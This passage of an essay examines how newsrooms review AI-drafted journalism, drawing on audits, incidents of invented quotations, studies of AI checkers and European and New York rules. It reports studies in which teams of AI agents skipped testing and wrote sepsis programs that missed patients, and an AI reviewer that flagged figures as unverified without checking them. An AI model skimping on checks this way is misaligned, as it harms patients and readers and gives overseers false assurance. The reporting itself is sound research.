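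Two of the researchers also wrote Pangram's technical report, so they are not neutral judges of its accuracy. However, false alarms probably account for little of the 9.1%. When the researchers ran the program on 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT, it flagged only five, or 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 newspaper articles it flagged would be false alarms. Of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, a second detector, GPTZero, classified 108 as human-written. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but both detectors found a lot of AI text.

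Russell and colleagues then reviewed 100 of the articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones. With samples of this size, the true rates are plausibly 32% to 51% and 2% to 11% respectively, so chance can't explain the difference.

The researchers counted factual inaccuracies in general as hallucinations, including wrong dates and statistics as well as invented quotations. For example, they compared quotations in the *Suncoast News* with the transcript of a Board of Commissioners meeting and could not find most of them, though many resembled things people had said. They also found that a federal program was due to expire in 2027, not 2030 as the *Santa Fe Reporter* had stated. *The Advocate-Messenger*, in an article about its own history, claimed to print five days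 a week when it printed only two.

Beyond these examples, the paper says only that the researchers reviewed the articles manually. It doesn't say how many claims they checked in each article, what they did with claims they couldn't verify, or whether they knew which articles Pangram had flagged. If they knew, they may have searched harder for errors in the AI articles. The 5% for human-written articles is also far below the rates in earlier newspaper audits, which suggests the researchers found only some of the errors, probably those that contradicted a source available online.

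One of the examples may not be an AI error. The *LA Sentinel* printed the claim that 52% of adult women in the United States are on Medicaid, the public health insurance program, when the true figure is 19%. The sentence begins "We know that", which sounds like a person speaking. If a speaker gave that figure, a reporter writing without AI could have printed it too.

### Did human revision fail?

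Russell and colleagues conclude that AI-generated information is often inaccurate and "not corrected by human revision". The errors they found did reach readers uncorrected, but the wording suggests that people had revised the articles, and the researchers don't know which articles anyone revised.

The audit found errors in 41 of 100 AI-generated articles, but this doesn't show how well the newspapers' editors catch errors, because the audit doesn't establish how many of the articles they read. If nobody at the newspapers had read 80 of the articles, and half of those contained an error, the unread articles would account for 40 of the 41 flawed ones. Editors would have let through only one flawed article among the 20 they did read, which would be an excellent result. If they had read all 100, they would have let through 41.

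The choice of articles further weakens the inference. The researchers sampled only articles that Pangram labelled entirely AI-generated, leaving out mixed articles, which made up 43% of all articles with AI text. An editor who rewrote half a draft would probably have moved it into the mixed group, so the sample overrepresents articles that people had barely changed. It may still include some carefully reviewed articles, because an editor who spends an hour checking a draft and changes only "2030" to "2027" leaves the text looking entirely AI-written.

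The two groups of articles also came from different kinds of newspapers. Papers with a circulation below 100,000 used AI in 9.3% of their articles, compared with 1.7% at larger papers. Small newspapers tend to have few editors, so they may print more errors whether a person or AI writes the draft. AI use was also more common in articles about weather, science and health than in those about crime or war, and articles on some subjects contain more facts that could be wrong.

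These differences probably explain only part of the gap. Most of the articles in the collection came from small and medium-sized newspapers, so a random sample of human-written articles would also have included many from such papers. The type of newspaper could explain the whole gap only if human-written articles at papers that use AI had about eight times as many visible errors as human-written articles in general. The audit is therefore good evidence that published AI-generated articles contain more errors than human-written ones. Comparing AI and human articles on the same subjects from the same newspapers would strengthen that evidence. To learn whether review failed, the researchers would also have to ask each newspaper who had read the draft.

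In a separate sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only seven disclosed the use of AI. Most of the newspapers (186) had no public policy on AI, while 12 had a policy that allowed it and two had one that banned it.

### The summer reading list

Individual incidents show more about review than the audit does, because editors often explain afterwards who had read the text. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a summer reading list that included books that do not exist. Tobitt collected the statements made after the incident.

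Marco Buscaglia, a freelance journalist, had used an AI agent to create the list. He could have looked up each title in a library catalogue, and he called his failure to check "a really bad error on my part". The list then went to King Features, which supplies ready-made content to newspapers. King Features said it had a strict policy against using AI to create content and that Buscaglia had not disclosed using it. Such a policy doesn't reveal whether a book is invented, and the company's statement doesn't mention anyone checking the titles.

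The *Sun-Times* was the last organisation that could have kept the list out of its pages, and it admitted that the section ran "without review from our editorial team". The editor of the *Inquirer* said the paper was looking for ways to improve its vetting of such supplements, which leaves open whether anyone there had read the list.

None of the editors at the *Sun-Times* saw the list, so training them to spot AI text would have made no difference. The newspaper instead changed its rules to require licensed material to meet its own editorial standards. This may help if someone reads the material. Newspapers that share a supplier will all print the same mistake if none of them checks, as with agency copy on the old wire desks.

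### The quotation from Pierre Poilievre

In April 2026 *The New York Times* printed a false quotation in which Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, called politicians who had switched parties "turncoats" and told them to resign their seats. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, which the article attributed to a speech in March.

According to the newspaper's correction, the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. The most important check was to compare it with the speech, which would have exposed the error, but apparently nobody did. The correction doesn't mention the editors. They may well have read the article carefully, but the words matched Poilievre's known views, so an editor without the speech had little reason to doubt them and almost no chance of catching the error. The newspaper corrected the article on 1 May, more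 than two weeks after publication.

Reporters elsewhere have made the same kind of mistake. Benj Edwards, who covered AI for the technology site Ars Technica, wanted to extract quotations from a blog post by the software engineer Scott Shambaugh. When one AI tool would not process the post, he pasted it into ChatGPT and ended up with paraphrases that he took for Shambaugh's own words. He was ill at the time and did not check them against the post. At the Danish newspaper *Berlingske*, a journalist asked an AI tool to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier article, but the tool never received the article and produced made-up results.

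In all three cases the reporter used AI to handle source material, and the false quotations entered the story before any editor saw it. An editor who checks the quotations against the reporter's notes may find that they match, because the notes contain the same AI text. Ars Technica now forbids reporters from using AI to extract or summarise material that they attribute to a named source. This rule removes the cause of the error, whereas another editor reading the story without the original source would probably miss it.

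### Checks that someone skipped

In May 2025 *Wired* published a story by a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard that turned out to be an AI fabrication. *Wired* normally gives first-time contributors a fact-check and a second edit by a more senior editor, but it admitted that this story had received neither a proper fact-check nor the senior edit. A fact-checker who tried to phone the people in the story would probably have found that something was wrong.

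*Wired* became suspicious when Blanchard made an unusual request for payment. The *Mississippi Free Press* discovered a fake columnist when the name on an invoice did not match the author's. The column had seemed ordinary to Kevin Edwards, the editor who published it. Checking payment details is a crude test of journalism, but it exposed both writers because it used evidence from outside the text.

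Also in May 2025, another Danish newspaper, *Politiken*, printed an AI-generated fact box with errors about an author's books and prizes. Its procedures required a person to check and approve such boxes. The editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, said that nobody had fact-checked this one and that staff had used the wrong AI tool.

Statements about review can also be wrong. The publisher of *Elle* in Belgium stated in a label that its editorial team had reviewed and edited certain AI-generated articles. An executive had earlier told the broadcaster VRT that the articles were part of a test and had not been editorially reviewed. The company may have reviewed them afterwards, but readers could not tell from the label whether it had.

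Some published text makes it hard to believe that anyone read the final version. *The Telegraph* ran a paragraph offering two additional subheadings for its article about Donald Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping. *Marie Claire Australia* left in a chatbot's explanation of why its new wording sounded better. An article on the website *Space Daily* opened with an AI's statement that it had all the verified sources it needed. Someone may have pasted these remarks in after the last edit, in which case the review happened too early to catch them.

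In 2026 *The Baltimore Sun* published two stories about Maryland politics that it said an AI tool had generated. One twice called Donald Trump the "former president" while he was in office. The Objective's *When The Baltimore Sun can’t get journalists to lower their standards* reports that the mistake cast doubt on the newspaper's claim that someone had reviewed both articles. The doubt is reasonable, though CNET's compound-interest story shows that an editor can read an article and miss an obvious mistake. Without a record of who reviewed the text and when, outsiders can't tell whether an editor missed the mistake or nobody reviewed the article.

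### Journalists who filmed the AI's mistakes

Researchers have watched journalists approve AI text in only a few settings. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025), two professional television journalists each made three short videos for social media over four weeks. An AI tool called ReelFramer turned a news article into a script, usually a conversation between characters the journalist would play. The journalists could edit the script or generate a new one before filming. A researcher acting as their editor then reviewed the videos and judged whether each problem came from the AI or the journalist.

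The researchers had earlier run a 14-week version of the study with five student journalists. The table shows the problems the editor found. Major problems required the journalist to film the whole video again, while minor ones required only a partial reshoot or edit.

| Group | Videos | Major problems from AI | Other major problems | Minor problems from AI | Other minor problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
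| Students | 26 | 11 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Professionals | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The professionals had therefore accepted and filmed nine problems that came from the AI, though the paper's breakdown by video gives eight. One script contained the line "How about I come and start training my own railings?" When the editor wondered whether "training railings" was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

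Journalists who speak a line on camera can't have merely skimmed it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the journalists deferred to the AI because they were experts in news but not in this style of video. If so, the results are less relevant to editors approving ordinary news stories, a format they know well. Most of the problems also concerned length, tone or clarity rather than false facts.

Both professionals said they edited about half of the AI's script, so they probably removed many other problems before filming. Because the researchers didn't count those, the study can't show what share of the problems the professionals caught. But it is another case where people edited heavily and still left in text that made no sense.

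Review by a second person helped. The editor, who had not spent hours with the script and was looking at it as a viewer would, caught the nonsense line. By their third video, neither professional needed to make changes. With only two professionals, though, the improvement could have come from easier stories. The two who went on to make videos also may not have been typical of the twelve journalists who filled in the initial questionnaire.

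### The case for AI drafting

Chris Quinn, the editor of Cleveland.com and *The Plain Dealer*, has publicly defended AI drafting. His newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. In January 2026 he hired Joshua Newman as an "AI rewrite specialist". According to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), reporters gather the information, and the specialist uses a chatbot to turn it into an article and then fact-checks it. An editor reviews the draft before the reporter checks it a final time. Most of the articles are short stories about the suburbs.

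Quinn argues that this has given reporters the equivalent of an extra workday each week, according to an article carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists. When a journalist later asked about the newspaper's AI-made videos, Quinn replied that the paper didn't have the resources "to do it any other way," according to Poynter.

If Quinn is right, many AI-drafted stories would not be written without AI. Suppose AI drafting lets a newspaper cover 40 more council meetings a month, and four of the articles contain an error. An audit would count the four errors, but not the 36 accurate articles that residents would otherwise never have read. The extra coverage would probably justify four wrong meeting times, but it would not justify four false accusations against council members.

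In Cleveland, the final review is also done by a reporter who attended the meeting. The reporter can compare the draft with notes and memory, and may recognise a misquotation that a copy editor would have to accept. Trattner (2026) similarly argues in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* that checking takes little effort for whoever did the work. CNET's editors lacked this advantage because the engine's explainers did not come from anyone's reporting.

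The same reporter may still overlook what the draft leaves out. In a test described by CJR, AI tools summarised transcripts of local government meetings in about a minute, while people took three to four hours to write each long summary. The best tool got fewer than 1% of the facts wrong, but the long AI summaries contained only about half the facts in the human ones. Some of the missing facts may not have mattered, and newer models may omit fewer. But a reporter who only checks that each sentence is true could approve a story that omits the meeting's most important vote.

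Quinn wrote, "We fact-check everything. Editors review it" (quoted in *AI Didn't Write This*). That describes the procedure but not how many errors it catches. Cleveland.com could find out by saving the AI drafts and checking a sample of drafts and published stories against recordings of the meetings.

The procedure also depends on people following it. In September 2026, the Cleveland.com reporter Kaitlin Durbin discovered that the site had published a story under her name while she was on her honeymoon. She said she had not written or reviewed any of it. Cleveland.com replaced her name with that of its Express Desk, which uses AI tools, and said it had added her byline in error. A reporter's byline on a Cleveland.com story evidently doesn't prove that the reporter gave it a final review, though the incident doesn't show that the story was inaccurate or that no editor had read it.

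Other publishers may be encouraging less careful checking. McClatchy, a newspaper chain, has told its journalists that its AI rewriting tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", but CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that the tool makes errors. Automation complacency begins when journalists believe such assurances and so see little reason to compare the rewritten story with the original.

In 2026, *The Daily Beast*, an American news site, tried using AI to draft "cheats", its name for 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that an error got through despite the site's guardrails. That error shows that the guardrails weren't perfect, but it doesn't show how many other errors they stopped.

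Defenders of AI drafting can fairly make the same objection to lists of scandals such as Tobitt's. A newsroom has no reason to announce that an editor deleted a false number from a draft. The few catches on the list mostly involve fake writers. The Toronto magazine *The Grind* delayed an issue after its editors strongly suspected that seven commissioned articles were AI-written. After noticing similar warning signs, Edwards withdrew three columns that the *Mississippi Free Press* had planned to publish.

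The lists also omit errors that nobody has noticed, which makes AI drafting look safer than it is. The false Poilievre quotation stayed in one of the world's most widely read newspapers for more than two weeks, although he is a prominent politician whose speeches are easy to find. An invented remark by a small-town school board member might never be discovered.

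## Norwegian newsrooms: an AI checker before the human ones

VG, Norway's largest newspaper, uses a second AI model to check AI-generated text before a journalist sees it, while most newsrooms that publish AI text have a person do the first check. As Trattner reported in November 2026, one model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of VG's roughly 200 new articles a day. The second model accepts or rejects these suggestions. The journalist then checks the accepted ones, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

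### Why the rejection rate is not a catch rate

In October 2026 the checking model rejected about one in six of the drafting model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. This figure doesn't show what share of the errors the checking model caught, because it may have accepted some faulty attempts and rejected some good ones.

Suppose the drafting model makes 600 attempts and the checking model rejects 100 of them. These two invented cases have the same rejection rate:

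| | Faulty attempts | Faulty attempts rejected | Sound attempts rejected | Faulty attempts accepted | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors | 50 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 80% |
| Many errors | 300 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 33% |

Changes in the rejection rate are just as hard to interpret. If it fell to one in twelve, the drafting model might have improved, or the checking model might have started to miss more errors. To calculate a catch rate, someone would have to check a sample of both accepted and rejected attempts against the articles.

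Checking a headline is easier than checking a news story, because the headline only has to be compared with the article. But that comparison won't catch an error in the article itself, such as a misspelled name that the headline repeats.

### The reporter as checker at Bergens Tidende

Bergens Tidende, a regional daily that Schibsted Media owns along with VG, doesn't currently allow AI to write its stories. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and AI writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks the short version, and then an editor does.

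The paper's development editor told Trattner that the reporter needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check an AI-drafted summary, and the editor needs another minute or two. Writing the summary by hand would take the reporter three to five minutes. About one in ten summaries needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary misses what the reporter considers the main point.

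These are one editor's estimates, and nobody at the newsrooms had measured the time. Trattner also discloses that Schibsted Media and Bergens Tidende help fund his research centre. Even if the estimates are right, two slow checks could take four minutes in total, about as long as writing the summary. But an editor would presumably look at a human-written summary too, in which case AI does save time.

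The "one in ten" counts only the problems that reporters notice. It amounts to about two fixes a day across the newsroom, mostly for grammar or emphasis, so a reporter could go months without seeing an invented fact. In laboratory search experiments, people often missed targets this rare.

The development editor said the summaries "almost never" contain hallucinations, while Johanna Johansson of Schibsted Media's AI unit called hallucinations "surprisingly common". Trattner notes that Johansson was talking about AI content in general, and that a narrow task such as summarising a finished story may produce fewer. He adds that reporters who know the material may spot the remaining ones faster. The reporters may also overlook some.

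### Why knowing the story makes checking faster

The reporter who wrote an article can recognise a wrong date in its summary without looking it up, and can notice when the summary leaves out the main point. A colleague would first have to read the whole article.

Faster checking can also mean fewer escaped errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, shows this with a model borrowed from search theory. A draft contains an error with probability *q*, and a checker needs κ minutes on average to find it. After *V* minutes of checking, the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error is:

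q × e^(−V/κ)

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it is expected to save more than a minute later. If an escaped error costs *c* minutes and repairing one before release costs *R*, the checker should stop when the remaining chance of an error has fallen to:

κ / (c − R)

Suppose a missed error takes up 600 minutes, fixing one found during the check takes 10, and 10% of drafts contain an error. A checker who needs five minutes on average to find an error should check each draft for about 12 minutes, which leaves an error in 0.85% of drafts. A checker who needs one minute on average should check for about 4 minutes, which leaves an error in 0.17%. The faster checker spends about eight fewer minutes on each draft and misses about a fifth as many errors.

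The stopping point doesn't depend on *q*. In this model, a better drafting AI saves checking time but doesn't reduce escaped errors until its drafts are good enough to publish unchecked.

These results assume that the checker knows how often drafts are wrong and can find any error given enough time. The second assumption fails when the checker is a reporter who misheard a source, because a summary that repeats the mistake will look right to them.

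### Eleven AI checkers and seven omissions

A newsroom might catch more errors with several AI checkers than with one, but some could still get through. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text, then gave the papers to nine versions of commercial language models and two paid reviewing tools. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. All eleven together found 93.

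If the systems had missed errors independently, the share escaping all eleven would be:

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.43 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

That is about 0.02 of the 100 errors, but seven escaped, all of which Litvak had made by deleting something. From one paper, for example, Litvak removed the details of the study's advance registration and the researchers' statement that they had reported every measure. Without that information, readers can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results that suited them, but none of the systems flagged that it was missing.

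Some overlap was to be expected, because several systems were versions of the same model. Litvak also ran the language models on the same papers three times and found no additional errors. Adding a different kind of system helped more. Refine.ink, one of the paid tools, found only 57 errors, fewer than five of the language models did, but it added more to the best model's findings than any other system. Testers similarly complemented code readers in the railway-signalling experiment.

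The number of unfound errors, seven, depends on how many difficult deletions Litvak planted. The first set of errors had been too easy for the models, so Litvak made a harder one, partly by deleting text. If the set had included more deletions, 20 errors might have gone unfound. Litvak also didn't check every planted error by hand, so one or two of the seven may not have been real problems.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 24 papers from eight fields by replacing passages instead of deleting them. They ran six language models in the same reviewing program, OpenAIReview. The table compares the results with those expected if misses were independent.

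| Study | AI checkers | Found by the best | Found by all together | Expected to escape if independent | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 11 | 71% | 93% | 0.02% | 7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 6 | 71.6% | 83.3% | 0.7% | 16.7% |

AI checkers therefore miss some of the same errors even when nobody has deleted anything. But the 16.7% figure may be too high. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of their planted errors by hand and found that two were not errors and five were ambiguous, so the models may have been right not to flag some of those seven.

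Both studies still give good reason to use more than one AI checker. The best single system missed 29 of Litvak's errors, and the other ten found 22 of those. Human reviewers at the *BMJ* found only about a third of the major errors planted in medical papers, although the papers and errors were too different for a fair comparison.

Litvak's systems were given only the altered papers, whereas a model checking a summary can compare it with the full article. That should make omissions easier to find, but Litvak cites a 2025 benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they had both versions. Newer models may do better. Until someone tests them on news, a reporter who notices when a summary leaves out the main point is probably a better safeguard against omissions than another AI checker.

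### Checkers that have to open the source

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Some of the errors misrepresented cited works. The researchers' own reviewing system, Skepthical, always retrieves the cited papers and compares them with the claims. It found 47% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while no other system found more than 27%. The coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but, according to its logs, never did.

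In the machine-learning papers, Skepthical's advantage on citations disappeared. The researchers think the models had learned more of that literature in training, so they could recognise some false claims without opening the source. A local council meeting is more like the astrophysics case, because a model probably can't check claims about what anyone said there without reading the minutes.

When staff at Fjell-Ljom, a small newspaper in the Norwegian town of Røros, asked a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting, the summary several times contained quotations, although the minutes contained none. Vold (2026), in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, writes that adding a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem.

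Litvak gained nothing by giving a model the same task again. Fjell-Ljom's second pass had a narrower task, which may explain why it helped, but Vold gives no figures and says the paper has not yet built systematic, repeatable tests. An ordinary text search could also do this check, because a genuine quotation should appear word for word in the minutes. Vold says the paper prefers fixed rules to generative AI wherever rules are enough.

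### The cost of false alarms

An AI checker that flagged every sentence would catch every error but would be useless to an editor. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors, so an editor would have to read about 51 comments per paper to find about seven planted errors. Many of the other comments may also have been correct, since the papers had flaws besides the planted ones, but Litvak did not check.

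Combining the systems would make this worse. The eleven together made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper. An editor who spent two minutes on each comment would need about 12 hours for one paper, although merging duplicates would reduce that considerably.

Nguyen and colleagues did not measure false alarms in their planted-error test either, but they studied user feedback on a public version of OpenAIReview. Users disliked 283 comments, and a language model that sorted the reasons classified 109 of them (38.5%) as false alarms. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so 38.5% isn't the program's false-alarm rate.

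According to the same classification, another 63 of the disliked comments were correct, but the writers had dismissed them. An AI checker that only advises people can therefore find an error that stays in the text. The same thing happened at *Rolling Stone* when editors overruled the fact-checker's query.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by running each system on papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. Among flags about mathematics, the share was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These figures leave out ambiguous flags, and AI models did most of the judging, so people might have rejected more. In the audit by Bianchi and colleagues, people examined every flag in the sample and found that 17% were wrong.

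In that audit, the human reviewers considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, but the program had marked only 62 of those as serious. A journal that forwarded only the flags marked as serious might have saved time, but it would have missed the other 24 substantive mistakes, or 28%.

False alarms probably cause much less trouble at VG than in a system that sends an editor a query about every doubtful sentence. If the checking model wrongly rejects a headline, the drafting model can suggest another or the journalist can write one, and nobody has to read an explanation of what was supposedly wrong. A newsroom can therefore use a strict AI check on headlines, even if it would be too strict for a system that queries editors.

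### AI agents that check less in teams

VG's checking model has one defined job. When several AI agents share a larger job, each may check less than a single agent would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model, in which one manager divided the work among eight programmers.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but doing both was impossible on the test data. Teams tended to write programs that missed a larger share of cases than single agents' programs did. The difference was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

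The researchers used a language model to search the agents' logs for reasons for the gap. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap across models shrank from 24 points to 4. This is good evidence that reduced checking explains most of the gap in this task, but it isn't proof, because the researchers did not control the behaviours directly. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the models.

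Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. They got the best results when they put one agent in charge of the finished program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and gave everyone a written safety specification. Cymek's human pairs similarly did better when partners expected feedback on their own performance.

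These agents were writing software, so the results apply to newsrooms only by analogy. The results give little reason to worry about VG's headlines, but they are more relevant to a newsroom that lets a team of agents research, write and check whole articles. If one agent checks the quotations and another checks the numbers, they might do both correctly and still miss that the article accuses the wrong person.

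### Does an AI check make people less careful?

No experiment seems to have tested whether journalists check less carefully after an AI checker has approved a text. The closest evidence comes from the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot and found fewer of the defects it had missed. VG's journalists see only what the checking model has accepted, so they may also underestimate how many mistakes the drafting model makes.

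Lijo ran a direct test, but on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, instead of a person. It received 40 short briefs, each with nine figures from companies' financial reports, and 12 of the briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer could look up any figure in the original report. It was instructed to count each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost.

When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer caught all 12 errors. When Lijo told it that only 3% of drafts were wrong, it caught three. It made about seven fewer lookups per brief and looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs. When Lijo added a warning to treat the 3% as unverified, the reviewer still caught only five. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, it noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

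Skipping the checks was sensible under the reviewer's instructions. Looking up all nine figures took 27 minutes, while an error rate of 3% implied an average loss of only 18 minutes per brief. At the true rate of 30%, the average loss would have been 180 minutes. The reviewer corrected every wrong figure it looked up, so it missed errors only by not checking.

The test is weak evidence about journalists, because people rarely calculate like this and it used one model and only 12 faulty briefs in each condition. But it shows how a careful reviewer can fail because someone has overstated how reliable the drafts are. A newsroom could make the same mistake by telling its staff that an AI checker has already removed most of the errors, when the newsroom has measured only how many drafts the checker rejects.

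An AI check, like a better drafting model, can be worth having even if it makes people less careful. If VG's checking model caught half the errors, fewer would reach readers unless the journalists' miss rate at least doubled.

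## Designing the approval of AI drafts

European law now gives publishers a reason to have a person review AI-written text, but it doesn't require that review to catch a particular share of errors. Publishers who want a particular catch rate have to design their approval process to achieve it. Researchers have tested some ways of doing this, mostly on tasks other than editing.

### What European law accepts as review

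Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They don't need a label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The rule covers, for example, an AI summary of a newspaper's article about a town council, but not a doctor's reply to a single patient, which isn't published.

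In guidelines dated 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) said that review requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Editorial control means that an editor has and uses the authority to change or reject the text. Correcting the grammar, approving a draft after a glance or having another AI system review it is not enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the publisher loses the exemption.

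The check by VG's model therefore couldn't qualify for the exemption by itself, though the journalist's check afterwards could. A rule that someone must check the text isn't enough either. *Politiken* had such a rule when it printed its faulty fact box, but nobody had followed it.

A voluntary code of practice from the European Commission (2026) describes how publishers can show that they review AI text. News organisations already bound by editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other publishers that sign the code need a policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for review, but they don't have to record each review. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the law.

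In their submission *Innspill fra SJF og NJ om redaksjonell uavhengighet i KI forordningen* (2026), the Swedish and Norwegian journalists' unions called the stricter documentation requirements in an earlier draft a direct interference with editorial freedom. The concern is serious because a regulator who could demand a record of every edit might learn a lot about unpublished reporting. A newsroom could still keep an internal log of who checked each draft and which sources they opened.

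### Automation bias in Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing the systems to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but they don't normally include tools that draft news articles.

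These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Leaseurope (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The postponement became law in July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

Knowing that AI drafts contain mistakes probably won't help approvers much on its own. Skitka's students knew that their automated aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong directions. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

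Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate verification makes sense because second inspectors in Cymek and Manzey's simulated chemical plant checked much less when they could see a reliable colleague's verdict.

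### New York's bill on AI in news

The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a conspicuous label on news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. A court could order a publisher to stop violations and fine it $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one. An earlier version also required a human employee with editorial control to review AI content before publication, according to the New York State Senate. The legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill in June 2026, as the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) explains.

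The New York bill exempts anything eligible for copyright registration, so it would reward editing, whereas the European exemption rewards checking. American copyright protects only what a person has created. An editor who rewrites much of an AI draft may therefore make it eligible without checking any facts, but confirming every fact without changing the text probably wouldn't make it eligible.

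The bill was still awaiting a decision by Governor Kathy Hochul on 4 November 2026, according to NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026). She has until 31 December to decide. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that forcing news organisations to label their work raises constitutional problems.

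Later in November, Hochul vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI systems warn users that their answers might be wrong. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that her reasons included a possible conflict with free-speech protections. But her main complaint was that the bill covered every generative AI system regardless of context, including those used for fiction and art, so the veto is a weak guide to what will happen to a bill about news.

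### Training reviewers with faulty drafts

People can learn to check a machine more carefully by seeing it fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people use an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated control system. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others. The researchers cautioned that such training might not eliminate complacency.

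A companion experiment shows how specific the benefit is. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey taught engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that announced and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half the students and caught all ten for the rest.

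In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% also missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had already seen the aid miss faults. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from a single failure what they had not learned from the warning.

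But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, and the training made no difference. The students had learned to look for missed faults but not to question diagnoses. A fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had called up all the information they needed to reject it.

Training for editors should include each kind of error they need to catch. An editor who has practised only on misspelled names may get better at checking names but still overlook an invented quotation or a missing fact. The training should include drafts with important omissions, since doctors and AI checkers both have trouble with these.

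The extra vigilance takes effort. Students who had seen the aid miss faults looked up information about 19 times a minute when nothing seemed wrong, compared with 14 times for the others. The benefit may also fade, as it did within six months among the *BMJ*'s reviewers. Bahner and colleagues tested their students immediately after training, so a newsroom would have to find out how often to repeat the exercise.

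### Making a judgment before seeing the draft

Another approach is to make people think about a problem before the AI's answer can influence them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose ingredient substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. A simulated AI gave advice that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to choose an answer before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or click to request it.

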